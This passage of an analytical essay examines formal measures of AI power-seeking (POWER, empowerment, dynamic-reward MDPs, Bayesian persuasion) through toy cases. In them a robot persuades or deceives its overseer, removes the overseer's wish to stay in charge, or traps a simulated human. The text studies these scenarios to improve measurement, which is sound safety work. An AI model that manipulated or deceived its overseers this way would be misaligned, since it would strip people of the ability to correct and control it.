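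The same problem arises with states in an MDP. One overseer may be permissive by temperament, and another because the robot spent months working to make them so. The robot can have the same future options in both cases, and then every option-based measure gives it the same score. Dowding's test is to challenge the group's interests and see whether the group can respond. That test would show whether the robot can persuade a hostile overseer now, but not why the present overseer is permissive.

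Dowding allows that people can accept their own domination. Much of his dispute with Lukes is about how often we need to invoke a powerful group to explain this acceptance. Workers may fail to press for a law that would benefit them because organising takes effort and each hopes that others will do it, even if nobody has shaped what they want. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, also distinguishes people who dominate others knowingly from those who do so without realising it. Lukes later replied that power can be most effective when it is hardest to observe. A formal model removes the difficulty of observation, but its builder still has to decide which results count.

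### POWER in games with several players

The lever calculation treats the overseer as part of the environment. Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games in which every player has goals. At the start, each player receives a "type", which determines what that player gets rewarded for. The players then all act at once, each following a strategy that assigns actions to types. A player's POWER is

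E over the player's types of [max over the player's actions of expected reward, given the other players' strategies]

In Stavrianos's example of a team project, you have the most POWER when your teammates carry out your every wish and the least when they sabotage whatever you want. Their cooperation matters only for what it lets you achieve.

The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. This follows because a player's POWER is at least the reward that their actual strategy earns, and equals it only if that strategy is a best response. The actual rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to c or more.

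For example, suppose the overseer hides a parcel in room A or B, and the robot searches one of them. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it finds the parcel, and the overseer gets 1 if the robot doesn't. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of 1/2, so their total POWER is 1. If the overseer always uses A and the robot always searches B, each could guarantee a reward of 1 given what the other is doing, so the total is 2. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as players get better at exploiting each other's mistakes.

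This supports the defence for open conflicts. When both sides play well, any increase in the robot's POWER reduces the overseer's, even though the formula has no separate term for influence. But if the robot persuades the overseer to want the parcel found, their rewards rise together, so the game is no longer constant-sum and the theorem doesn't apply. This case concerned Lukes most. The model can't represent the persuasion either, because players receive their types before they act and their actions can't change them.

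POWER also fails to account for deception. If the robot convinces the overseer that A is the safest hiding place and then always searches A, the overseer always loses. Yet the overseer's POWER is 1, because hiding the parcel in B would always work. The formula counts that option even though the deception has kept the overseer from choosing it.

Stavrianos suspects that scarcity disappears when all players have identical rewards, and the follow-up post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats identical and opposed rewards as two ends of a range. A commenter on the original post raised the practical problem that calculating anyone's POWER now requires knowing what everybody else will do.

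### Simulations with a human and an AI

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) take a more experimental approach in *Instrumental convergence*, placing a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze with 31 cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. For each of many random reward functions, they train the human agent in a fixed environment and freeze the policy it learns. They then train the AI agent against the frozen policies. They use this order because they assume AI systems will learn so much faster than people that human behavior will seem fixed by comparison.

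Each agent's POWER is the normalised value its learned policies earn, averaged over pairs of reward functions. The human agent's POWER does not count clever responses to the AI if the human never learned them, so this version avoids the problem with the deceived overseer.

The two agents' reward functions were statistically independent, but their interests still conflicted. With a discount rate of 0.1, which makes the agents very short-sighted, the human agent's POWER in one cell was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where the AI had more options. Across all positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was −0.54. The conflict arose because each joint position has its own reward, so the AI changes what the human receives by moving. Blocked paths were not the cause, since the agents could walk through each other.

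Harris and simonsdsuo then barred the agents from sharing a cell. This reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options when they stand close together and so both do better apart. Between far-sighted agents it increased the conflict:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

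The far-sighted AI had the most POWER in positions from which it could soon trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had low POWER in those same positions. This is good evidence that an option-based measure can capture one agent's control over another without a special term for it. But the control is physical, and it benefits the AI because the AI's reward functions depend partly on the human's location. The AI can't change the human's goals in this set-up.

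These results only partly fill a gap that Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" seeking POWER disempowers other agents. The constant-sum theorem covers only players whose interests are completely opposed, and the simulations cover small mazes. Stavrianos's post also treats reward functions as goals. Turner has since warned, in a note on a copy of the post, that rewards shape an AI system during training and don't specify what it is trying to achieve.

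### Influence wanted for its own sake

A missionary may want converts whether or not they ever help the mission. If the robot in the lobby wants the student to become a monk in the same way, the conversion is the robot's goal, rather than a means of getting into a room.

The defence can accommodate this case by adding the student's vocation to the list of outcomes. This is compatible with the idea of power as an ability, and Tarsney's framework allows utility functions over any finite set of at least three outcomes. With three open rooms and two possible vocations, the robot can choose among six combinations. If each combination has an independent uniform reward, and we again ignore the step used to send the message, the robot's POWER rises from 3/4 to 6/7.

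Under this defence, the score depends on how finely the model describes people's minds. If the model distinguishes ten vocations, a robot that can talk the student into any of them has POWER 10/11, or about 0.91, even with only one room open. A robot with all three rooms open and no influence over the student has 0.75. Giving less weight to vocations in the distribution D would reduce the gap, but someone would have to choose the weights. The defence is also inconsistent with the claim that changing minds is only ever a means.

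### Effects outside the model

Influence can also take a long time to have an effect. Suppose the robot is free to change rooms, and persuades a vetoing overseer who then takes k steps to get the other doors open. The robot gains γᵏ times as much POWER as if they had opened at once. For k = 30, that is about 4% of the immediate gain when γ = 0.9 and 74% when γ = 0.99. Empowerment over n steps has a sharper cut-off, since it ignores anything that happens after step n. Harris and simonsdsuo saw a similar effect in the maze, where the AI's advantage from trapping the human emerged fairly abruptly at a discount rate somewhere above 0.9.

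A longer horizon solves this problem but has drawbacks. In the limit where γ equals 1, Turner and colleagues' formula depends only on long-run average reward, so a door that opens tomorrow adds as much as one that opens in a hundred years, provided the robot is still there to use it. The modeller also has to predict how long the overseer will stay persuaded, and that prediction becomes less reliable as the horizon grows.

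Leaving something out of the state is harder to repair. Suppose the student would have become a health inspector with the authority to close the building if they had stayed in medicine. By talking them into a monastery, the robot has removed a future check on itself. A defender can correctly reply that the measure would have registered this gain if the model had included it. But a defender can say the same whenever a score seems too low, so the reply can't reassure anyone who has to rely on a particular model. Lukes and Haglund argue that every definition of power reflects a moral and political viewpoint, including those that theorists offer as purely analytic. Such a viewpoint can enter through the choice of which consequences to model, even when the formula is neutral.

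If the student's present wishes affect who can enter the building later, a modeller who counts influence only through its eventual results still has to include those wishes in the state, even if no reward function refers to them. The robot's location and action alone don't determine the probabilities of what happens next, so a model that records only physical outcomes would fail the Markov condition, and POWER would have no well-defined value in it.

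## The view that other agents' goals should be added to the state

If a model of rooms and doors leaves out influence over what people want, an obvious fix is to add their goals to the model. The robot's options would then include what it can get the overseer or the student to want, as well as where it can go.

### A model in which goals can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, as a list of five things:

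(S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ})

S is the set of ordinary states and A is the set of actions open to an AI system. Θ is the set of goal states a person can be in. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the chance that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value a person in goal state θ would put on moving from s to s′ through action a. Carroll and colleagues use θ broadly, for anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions.

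In their simplest example, an AI system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more of it. If the system stops, Bob goes back to his original views.

Nothing physical changes here. The model has a single ordinary state, so measures that count only ordinary states give the system the lowest possible scores: a POWER of 1/2 under uniform rewards, and 0 bits of empowerment. If the measures count Bob's goal state as well, the system can choose between two states and stay in either. Its POWER is then 2/3 and its empowerment is 1 bit. (These scores, and all the arithmetic about the building below, come from no published source.)

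The scores depend on the transition probabilities T but not on the functions R_θ, which describe how Bob judges the system rather than what the system might want.

*Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that external states are not enough to judge a person's empowerment when an AI system also shapes what the person believes and wants. Such a system could leave all of a person's external options open while narrowing what they are able to value or consider. The paper's model also separates the system's actions from the "interaction structure", which is the way an interface presents information and frames choices. Designers and institutions control this structure.

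This argument is about the person's empowerment and not the AI system's, but part of it carries over. Write X′ for the later physical outcome and Θ′ for the later goal state. For any way of choosing the actions A,

I(A; X′) ≤ I(A; X′, Θ′)

because an observer who sees more can't learn less about what the robot did. Counting goal states can therefore raise the robot's empowerment or leave it the same, but never lower it.

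### Two separate decisions

Adding the overseer's goals to the state can mean two things, one of which is often necessary. As with the future health inspector, a model fails the Markov condition if it leaves out goals that can change and that affect what happens next. Suppose a message makes a vetoing overseer permissive with probability 0.6. The robot is in the lobby whether or not it has sent the message, but "go to A" works 60% of the time if it has and never if it hasn't. The modeller therefore has to add θ to the state, or a substitute such as a record of past messages. If the student's wishes change but affect nothing else in the model, the modeller can leave them out.

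Putting θ in the state doesn't by itself change what the measures count. In the earlier calculations for the building, the overseer's goals were already in the state, and the student's conversion still scored zero because the rewards depended only on the robot's location. What matters is a second decision:

| Measure | What the modeller has to decide |
| --- | --- |
| POWER | whether D includes rewards R(x, θ) or only R(x) |
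| Attainable utility | whether the list of goals can include "the overseer wants every door open" |
| Reachability | whether a target state specifies what the overseer wants |
| Empowerment | whether the sensor registers what the overseer wants |

The view is therefore clearer as the claim that a measure of power should count what other people come to want among the outcomes an agent can bring about.

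### What the repair gets right

Suppose we score the robot just before its preparatory move, ignore the step that the move takes, and give every reachable combination of a room and a goal state an independent uniform reward. A robot that can persuade the vetoing overseer can reach four combinations. It can stay silent and end up in C with the veto in place, or speak and end up in any of three rooms with a permissive overseer. A robot that can pick the locks can also reach three rooms, but the overseer vetoes throughout, so the robot can reach only three combinations.

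| What the robot is able to do | POWER without this ability | POWER, counting rooms | POWER, counting rooms and wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuade a vetoing overseer to permit | 1/2 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Pick a vetoing overseer's locks | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Turn a permissive overseer into a zealot for room A | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Talk the student out of medicine | 3/4 | 3/4 | 6/7 |

The last column fits the critics' intuitions better, because being able to persuade the student now adds to the robot's power, and persuasion scores higher than lock-picking. The repair also deals with effects that arrive late or fall outside the model. If the student would have become a health inspector, the modeller doesn't have to foresee the inspection, because the ability to change the student's plans counts straight away.

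But these scores measure the ability to change minds, and using that ability does not raise them. Suppose the robot can send only one message. Whether it has persuaded the overseer or picked the locks, it can then reach three rooms with one goal state, so its POWER is 3/4. The zealot still leaves it with a single combination and a POWER of 1/2. The smaller state gives the same scores.

Attainable utility reflects a change in what the overseer wants only if someone has put a goal about it on the list. Take the goal "the overseer wants every door open", worth 1 per step with γ = 0.9. Its attainable utility is 10 once the robot has persuaded the overseer, and 0 if the robot picked the locks instead and has no messages left.

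### Three rooms and k goal states

Now suppose the overseer leaves all three rooms open whatever else they think, and that the robot can put them into any of k goal states. To keep the count simple, let the robot do this in the same step as it enters a room, and let the result last. It can then choose among 3k combinations and stay in any of them, so

POWER = 3k/(3k + 1)

Empowerment = log₂(3k) = log₂ 3 + log₂ k

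| Goal states the robot can choose between | POWER | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 6/7, or about 0.857 | 2.58 bits |
| 1,024 | about 0.9997 | 11.58 bits |

Even a simple model of the overseer's mind, with ten yes-or-no opinions, has 1,024 goal states. Ten of the 11.58 bits then come from the overseer's opinions and only 1.58 from the rooms.

The physical part of the score almost disappears. If someone locks B and C, a robot with no influence over the overseer drops from a POWER of 3/4 to 1/2. A robot that can set all ten opinions drops from 3072/3073 to 1024/1025, a fall of less than 0.001. If someone used POWER to check whether an AI system was gaining access to places it shouldn't enter, they would barely see a change.

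### How finely to describe a mind

As with the student's vocations, the score depends on how finely the modeller describes people. The DR-MDP definition doesn't fix the level of detail, because Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best current learning technique would infer about their present evaluations. A more sensitive technique could find more goal states in the same overseer, and the robot's score would rise even though neither the robot nor the overseer had changed.

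Carroll and colleagues also leave open which changes should count. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast. They think it is debatable whether this changes the person's reward function, but current techniques may record it as a change. If it counts as one, a robot that serves its overseer breakfast has influenced what the overseer wants.

Physical descriptions have a similar problem, since a modeller could divide each room into a thousand floor tiles. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. But a modeller who knows what the score will be used for can usually say which physical differences matter. It is harder to say which differences between minds matter, and the critics wanted the measure to help with that.

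One reply is to count only the differences the robot can sense, since Salge and colleagues intend empowerment to cover only influence that the agent can perceive. A robot that can tell only whether the overseer is pleased or displeased would then have k = 2, however subtle the overseer's views are.

This makes k less arbitrary, but it also makes a robot's measured power over people depend on how well it can read them. If the robot is given a detector that distinguishes 1,024 states of mind, its empowerment can rise by 9 bits even though its messages affect the overseer exactly as before. If a robot changed people's views without noticing, that influence would not count.

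### Favourite colours and facts about birds

Even if everyone agrees on a list of opinions, the formulas treat them all alike. Suppose one of the overseer's ten opinions is whether blue is nicer than green, and another is whether people should have the final say over the building. Being able to set either one adds 1 bit. If the robot can set only one opinion, its POWER is 6/7 whichever opinion that is. Yet a robot that can remove the overseer's wish to stay in charge seems far more powerful than one that can change the overseer's favourite colour.

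Adding goals to the state also counts influence over trivial opinions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* has an axiom under which power in two independent situations is the sum of the power in each. If that formula measured the robot's power instead of the person's, being able to choose which of eight colours is the person's favourite would add 3 bits, while being able to choose whether the person wishes to stay in charge would add 1 bit. The paper treats goals alike so that an AI system can support people without having to guess what they currently want, since their goals change and are hard to identify. That precaution is sensible when the system is scoring a person's options, but it is less suited to judging how seriously a system could affect a person.

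Because θ includes beliefs, ordinary conversation also counts as power. Suppose a robot can tell the overseer any one of 1,024 true facts about birds. Each fact leaves the overseer with a different belief, so the robot can choose among 1,024 goal states. That counts as 10 bits of power, compared with 1.58 bits for being able to enter every room in the building.

A defender could reply that real influence is unreliable, and that empowerment already allows for this. Suppose the robot can aim for either answer on whether people should stay in charge, and succeeds 90% of the time. The capacity of this channel is

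1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

Noise reduces the score, and it would keep most robots from getting close to 10 bits for deep convictions. Unfortunately, it has less effect on trivia. A robot that can reliably tell someone either of two facts about birds scores a full bit, but it scores less for a conviction that resists persuasion.

Another possible reply is to count preferences and ignore beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* makes this easy to write down by giving them separate variables. But people often want things because of what they believe. An overseer who learns that room B contains a gas leak will want it locked. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change in the overseer's reward function, but they also think it is very hard in practice to separate preferences from everything else that affects people's evaluations.

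### Settled and unsettled minds

Suppose the robot can either win the overseer's permanent support or leave them open to persuasion in both directions. All three rooms stay open in either case. With the overseer's permanent support, the robot can reach three combinations of room and overseer attitude, so its POWER is 3/4. If the overseer can still be persuaded either way, it can reach six, so its POWER is 6/7. The measures therefore give the robot a higher score when it leaves the overseer persuadable than when it secures their permanent support.

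This is partly reasonable, because a robot that might later want the overseer to oppose it does have more options with a wavering overseer. But it is the opposite of what Lukes meant, since the wavering overseer might still come to oppose the robot. An AI system built to maximise this score would also have a reason to keep people undecided.

The same openness can be good for the person. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that AI systems avoid closing off how people's values and beliefs might develop when it is unclear what those people really want. An overseer who can still reconsider has more control over their own future, and the robot also has more scope to influence them. The overseer's score and the robot's score can rise together, so a higher score for the robot doesn't show that the overseer has lost anything.

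### Giving some goals more weight

The simplest way to get rid of these results is to make the rewards ignore θ again. The robot's POWER in the three open rooms then returns to 3/4 for every k. Facts about birds add nothing to POWER, but neither does removing the overseer's wish to stay in charge, so the measure again misses the robot's influence over what the overseer wants.

Most defenders of the repair would look for something in between. The uniform D treats every combination alike, but nobody has to use it. To test this idea, let each reward function be a weighted sum

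R(x, θ) = (1 − w)u(x) + w v(θ)

where u and v are independent draws, uniform between 0 and 1 for each room and each goal state. The weight w says how much the goals in D care about the overseer's mind. The robot can choose the best room and the best goal state separately, so

POWER = (1 − w) × 3/4 + w × k/(k + 1)

This solves the problem of the vanishing rooms, since locking B and C now reduces measured power by (1 − w)/4 for any k. It also limits the effect of a finer description, because the second term cannot exceed w.

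Whether influence makes up for the loss of rooms now depends on w. A robot with no influence gets w/2 from the second term, because it has to accept the overseer's present state of mind. Being able to set one yes-or-no opinion raises this to 2w/3, a gain of w/6. So a robot that gives up two rooms in exchange for control over that opinion gains power if

w/6 > (1 − w)/4, which means w > 0.6

With 1,024 goal states, the threshold falls to about 1/3. The formula doesn't determine whether the exchange makes the robot more powerful until someone chooses w.

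The same happens with the two opinions. If favourite colour has weight w₁, the wish to stay in charge has weight w₂, and the rooms have the remaining weight, then being able to set the first opinion adds w₁/6 to the score and being able to set the second adds w₂/6. If the modeller thinks the wish to stay in charge matters a hundred times as much and makes w₂ a hundred times w₁, being able to set it will add a hundred times as much to the score, but only because the modeller put that judgement into the weights.

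If the aim is to predict what AI systems will do, the weights can be estimates of how often such systems have each goal, rather than value judgements. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, so some goals are more likely than others. Such weights are reasonable for prediction, but they can leave out influence that matters to other people. A robot built to fetch parcels is unlikely to care, as an end in itself, whether the overseer wants to stay in charge. The weight on that opinion would be close to 0, so the robot would get almost no credit for being able to change it, however much the change mattered to the overseer.

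Human goals might be a better source of weights. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests deriving a set of possible human goals from what large language models have learned about goals in general, which would avoid collecting data on individuals. Weighting the robot's influence with such a set would favour the goals that people commonly have. Treating common goals as the important ones would still require a further judgement, and AI systems that influence what people want could change which goals are common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a different set of candidate goals gives different numbers, and that a robot maximising such a measure can game the choice of set.

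Empowerment has no distribution of goals to weight, so the reply can't be applied to it. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove that in models with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward function, provided that the possible rewards are spread evenly in all directions. When the distribution is uneven, a highly empowered state may give no such ability. For example, if the robot in the building is shut in room A with its 1,024 facts about birds, and D rewards only the choice of room, the robot has 10 bits of empowerment. But its POWER is only 1/2, the same as if it couldn't speak. A modeller could leave the bird facts out of the sensor, but that amounts to giving them a weight of 0.

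### What the larger state leaves open

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a different problem: what an AI system should optimise for a person whose preferences change. They argue that putting θ in the state and using a single reward function that depends on it would not resolve the question.

They read the suggestion in two ways. The first is that each step should be evaluated by the person's current goal state. This objective is definite but questionable, because in Bob's case it rewards the system for turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way. The second reading doesn't specify which goal state to use, so adding goals to the state doesn't settle how to evaluate each step.

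They also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary MDP. The construction records the whole history in the state and gives all the reward at the end, according to the chosen objective. Because it takes the objective as an input, it doesn't help in choosing one. *Constructive Alignment*, which favours modelling changes in preferences, agrees that the model needs further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements.

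Measures of power have the same gap. Carroll and colleagues describe a second AI system, a personal trainer that can nudge a user called Diana to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the nudges to continue. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards are identical to those in Bob's case, and only the story differs. Yet many people who object to what happens to Bob would be less troubled by the trainer.

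Any measure calculated from the DR-MDP must give the two systems the same score. With goal states counted equally, both have a POWER of 2/3 and 1 bit of empowerment. This is fine if the score is meant to show only how much each system can change. To show which system is more worrying, the score would have to weight the two cases differently because one is about conspiracy theories and the other about exercise, which the model doesn't record.

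## Measuring power over beliefs with Bayesian persuasion

We can also measure an agent's influence by how much its messages change what someone else does. Economists have an exact theory of this for messages that change beliefs. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that one person can often sway another simply by choosing what information the other receives, even if the other is perfectly rational and knows the first person's motives. Their theory also quantifies how much the first person gains.

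### The sender, the receiver and the signal

The model has a sender and a receiver. Some fact about the world, ω, such as whether a defendant is guilty, matters to the receiver's decision. Neither player knows ω at the start, and both hold the same prior belief μ₀ about it.

The sender chooses a signal, which is a set of possible messages and a probability π(s | ω) of each message s for each value of ω. A forensic test is a signal in this sense, and so is a school's rule for awarding grades. The sender has to commit to the signal before learning what it will show, and can't hide or alter the result. The receiver knows which signal the sender chose, sees the message, and updates by Bayes' rule:

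μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω)μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′)μ₀(ω′), summed over all values ω′

The receiver then takes the action that is best for them given the new belief μₛ. By assumption, a receiver who finds two actions equally good picks the one the sender prefers.

Let τ(s) be the overall probability of message s. Bayes' rule implies that the receiver's beliefs after the message, averaged over all the messages they might have received, equal the prior:

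Σ τ(s)μₛ = μ₀

A test that sometimes makes a judge more confident of guilt must therefore make the judge less confident at other times. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. The sender can't change a rational receiver's average belief, but can choose a signal that produces any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior.

To find the best signal, let v̂(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. Draw this as a graph, with the belief along the bottom. By mixing messages, the sender can get any weighted average of points on the graph, as long as the beliefs average to μ₀. The best of these averages lies on the concave closure V, which is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. One can picture it as a string pulled tight over the top. In symbols,

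V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(s)v̂(μₛ), over all sets of beliefs with Σ τ(s)μₛ = μ₀

The sender's gain is V(μ₀) − v̂(μ₀), the payoff from the best signal minus the payoff from sending nothing. It is the natural candidate for measuring the sender's power over the receiver's beliefs. If v̂ is concave, the gain is zero.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the results in full.

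The prosecutor's payoff v̂(μ) is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The string over this step runs in a straight line from 0 up to the corner of the step, so V(μ) = 2μ for beliefs up to 0.5. At the prior,

gain = V(0.3) − v̂(0.3) = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6

The line joins the beliefs 0 and 0.5, so the best signal leaves the judge with one of these two beliefs. For the average to be 0.3, the judge must end up with the belief 0.5 in 60% of cases. An investigation achieves this if it points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones.

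Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The investigation incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminated defendants are innocent, but convicts all 60 because each one's probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation and 30 people with a fully revealing one.

The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60% without changing the judge's accuracy, which is 70% either way. A judge who acquits everyone is right about the 70 innocent defendants. A judge who follows the investigation is also right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty people convicted and the 40 innocent people acquitted. (This calculation and the later ones about the building and other judges do not come from a published source.)

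The difference is large for the defendants, because 30 innocent people are convicted instead of 30 guilty people going free. The judge's payoff treats these errors as equally bad. A judge who thought wrongful convictions were worse would require more certainty. If that judge required a 0.9 probability of guilt, the prosecutor could secure convictions only 0.3/0.9, or a third, of the time. This judge would also be no better or worse off by their own standard, because the prosecutor's best signal leaves them indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever it secures a conviction. Following the signal therefore gives them the same expected payoff as acquitting everyone.

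When decisions are more complicated, the receiver can end up better off than with no signal. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), a human guesses a string of 0s and 1s, and an AI adviser that knows the string wants as many guesses of 1 as possible. If the digits are independent, the adviser's best signal leaves the human no better off than guessing from the prior. If they are correlated, the human may gain something, but the paper proves a limit on the gain that holds for every prior.

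### How the gain compares with the earlier measures

The prosecutor's gain equals Dahl's M, the change in the probability of a conviction due to the investigation. The same is true for any sender whose payoff is 1 for one action and 0 for every other. Bayesian persuasion adds to Dahl's measure by deriving the probabilities from what the receiver believes and wants.

Bayesian persuasion also gives a way to calculate the success probability assumed in the building example. Suppose that the vetoing overseer, who opens only room C, would open all three rooms if the robot's brakes were at least 50% likely to be sound, but currently thinks the probability is 30%. If the robot can choose which brake test an engineer runs, its best choice leads the overseer to open all three rooms 60% of the time. The robot's expected POWER is then 0.65, the same as with the earlier message that worked with probability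 0.6.

Changing the mind of the medical student in the lobby added nothing to the option-based scores, but it counts under this measure. Suppose the student would quit if they thought they were at least 50% likely to hate hospital work, and currently puts the chance at 30%. A robot that wants the student to quit, and can choose which ward they visit for a day, can raise the probability of quitting from 0 to 0.6. The measure records a gain of 0.6 even though the robot has no new options. Teaching the student facts about birds would add nothing unless it changed an action the robot cares about.

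But these improvements depend on which payoff the modeller gives the sender. The gain is the difference between two attainable utilities, where the outcomes include the receiver's action. The modeller still has to decide which of other people's actions to count, as they would when adding those people's goals to the state, but no longer has to decide how finely to distinguish their mental states.

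The gain also leaves out what Barry called luck. If the judge's prior is 0.49, the prosecutor's gain is 0.98. At 0.5, the judge convicts anyway, so the gain is 0. This is reasonable for a measure of what further messages could achieve, but it gives odd results when earlier messages have already worked. An adviser that has persuaded a person to agree with it on every question scores zero because it has nothing left to gain, though Lukes would call that person's agreement the result of power.

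### Receivers who make mistakes

Real people don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and later theory allows for this. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), the receiver moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct belief ν, and so acts on

αν + (1 − α)μ₀

where α = 1 is a perfect Bayesian and α = 0 is someone who ignores the message. Other people read too much into evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a formula from the economist David Grether that raises the likelihood π(s | ω) to a power β, so that β above 1 exaggerates the evidence.

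The table applies these formulas to the judge. In every row, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor knows the judge's bias and chooses the best signal for it.

| Judge | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receives no information | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect Bayesian | 60% | 70% |
| Moves only halfway (α = 0.5) | 43% | 87% |
| Exaggerates the evidence (β = 2) | 76% | 54% |
| Bayesian, but starts from a prior of 0.4 | 77% | 53% |

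The judge who moves halfway convicts only when the evidence supports a probability of guilt of at least 0.7. The prosecutor has to offer stronger evidence, which makes the verdicts more accurate. If α fell below 2/7, even conclusive evidence would not lead to a conviction, and the prosecutor's gain would be zero. The judge who exaggerates the evidence accepts a much weaker case and does worse than if they had heard nothing.

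Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be the cause. The table also shows why the sender's gain should be reported with the receiver's loss of accuracy. The prosecutor's gain is only modestly higher against the judge who exaggerates (0.76) than against the Bayesian judge (0.60), but the Bayesian judge loses no accuracy and the other loses 16 percentage points. Whether such a loss is what makes influence manipulative is a separate question.

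### Different priors and framing

The last row of the table drops the assumption that the sender and receiver share a prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extended the theory to such cases. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) also lets the sender influence the receiver's prior. The sender first chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, which contains no specific information about ω but shifts the receiver's prior, not necessarily by Bayes' rule. The sender then adds a signal in the usual way. If a slogan could raise the judge's prior probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor would secure a conviction every time without evidence, and the judge would be right only 30% of the time.

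This extension matters for measurement because much ordinary persuasion works through wording, but it also makes the measurement sensitive to the receiver's prior. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the signal is fixed, the sender's payoff can jump as the prior changes. For example, the prosecutor's signal is designed for a prior of 0.3. A judge who starts at 0.29 reaches only 0.488 after an incriminating report, and so acquits everyone. If the prior is one percentage point lower than estimated, the probability of conviction is therefore zero instead of 60%. If the prosecutor can redesign the signal for the new prior, the probability falls only to 58%. Dütting and colleagues also prove that, in general, the payoff is continuous in the prior when the sender chooses the best signal for each prior.

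Receivers may also know things the sender doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works if the sender knows how likely the receiver is to have each piece of private information. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a sender who has to learn these probabilities from experience.

### Information design

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a more general theory, information design, which also covers several receivers who care about one another's actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph doesn't extend easily to these receivers if the sender can write to each of them privately. Information design works with recommendations instead of beliefs. The sender tells a receiver what to do, and the recommendation has to be one that the receiver would willingly follow. For a single receiver with payoff u, this means that for every recommended action a and every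 alternative a′,

Σ μ₀(ω)π(a | ω)[u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0, summed over all values of ω

Economists call these obedience constraints. The one that matters for the judge is 0.3 × π(convict | guilty) ≥ 0.7 × π(convict | innocent). When π(convict | guilty) is 1, π(convict | innocent) can be at most 3/7, which is the value in the prosecutor's signal.

The recommendations that satisfy the constraints correspond to the feasible set in the option-based measures, since they are everything the sender could bring about through information. We can therefore average over the sender's goals, as POWER does. If conviction and acquittal have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, a sender with no influence always gets an acquittal, worth 1/2 on average, and one with full control of the verdict averages 2/3. The prosecutor can switch up to 60% of cases to a conviction when that has the higher reward,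 and so averages 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.6. On this scale, persuading a rational judge gives the prosecutor 60% of the gain that full control of the verdict would.

### If the sender can't commit

The prosecutor's power depends more on commitment than on any other assumption. Without commitment, the prosecutor's statements are cheap talk, which *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) defines as communication that costs nothing and nobody can directly verify. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction would always say "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing and acquit, and the gain would fall from 0.6 to 0. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree, but only in coarse categories.

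*Verification Required* (2026) contrasts cheap talk with an intermediate case, disclosure games, in which the sender can prove what it says but may stay silent. If proof is easy to provide, the receiver becomes suspicious of silence and tends to learn the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results still hold if the prosecutor may conceal findings, provided that whatever the prosecutor reports is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation took place. They also prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender a larger gain than their model does. The gain is therefore an upper limit on influence through information when the receiver is rational and shares the sender's prior.

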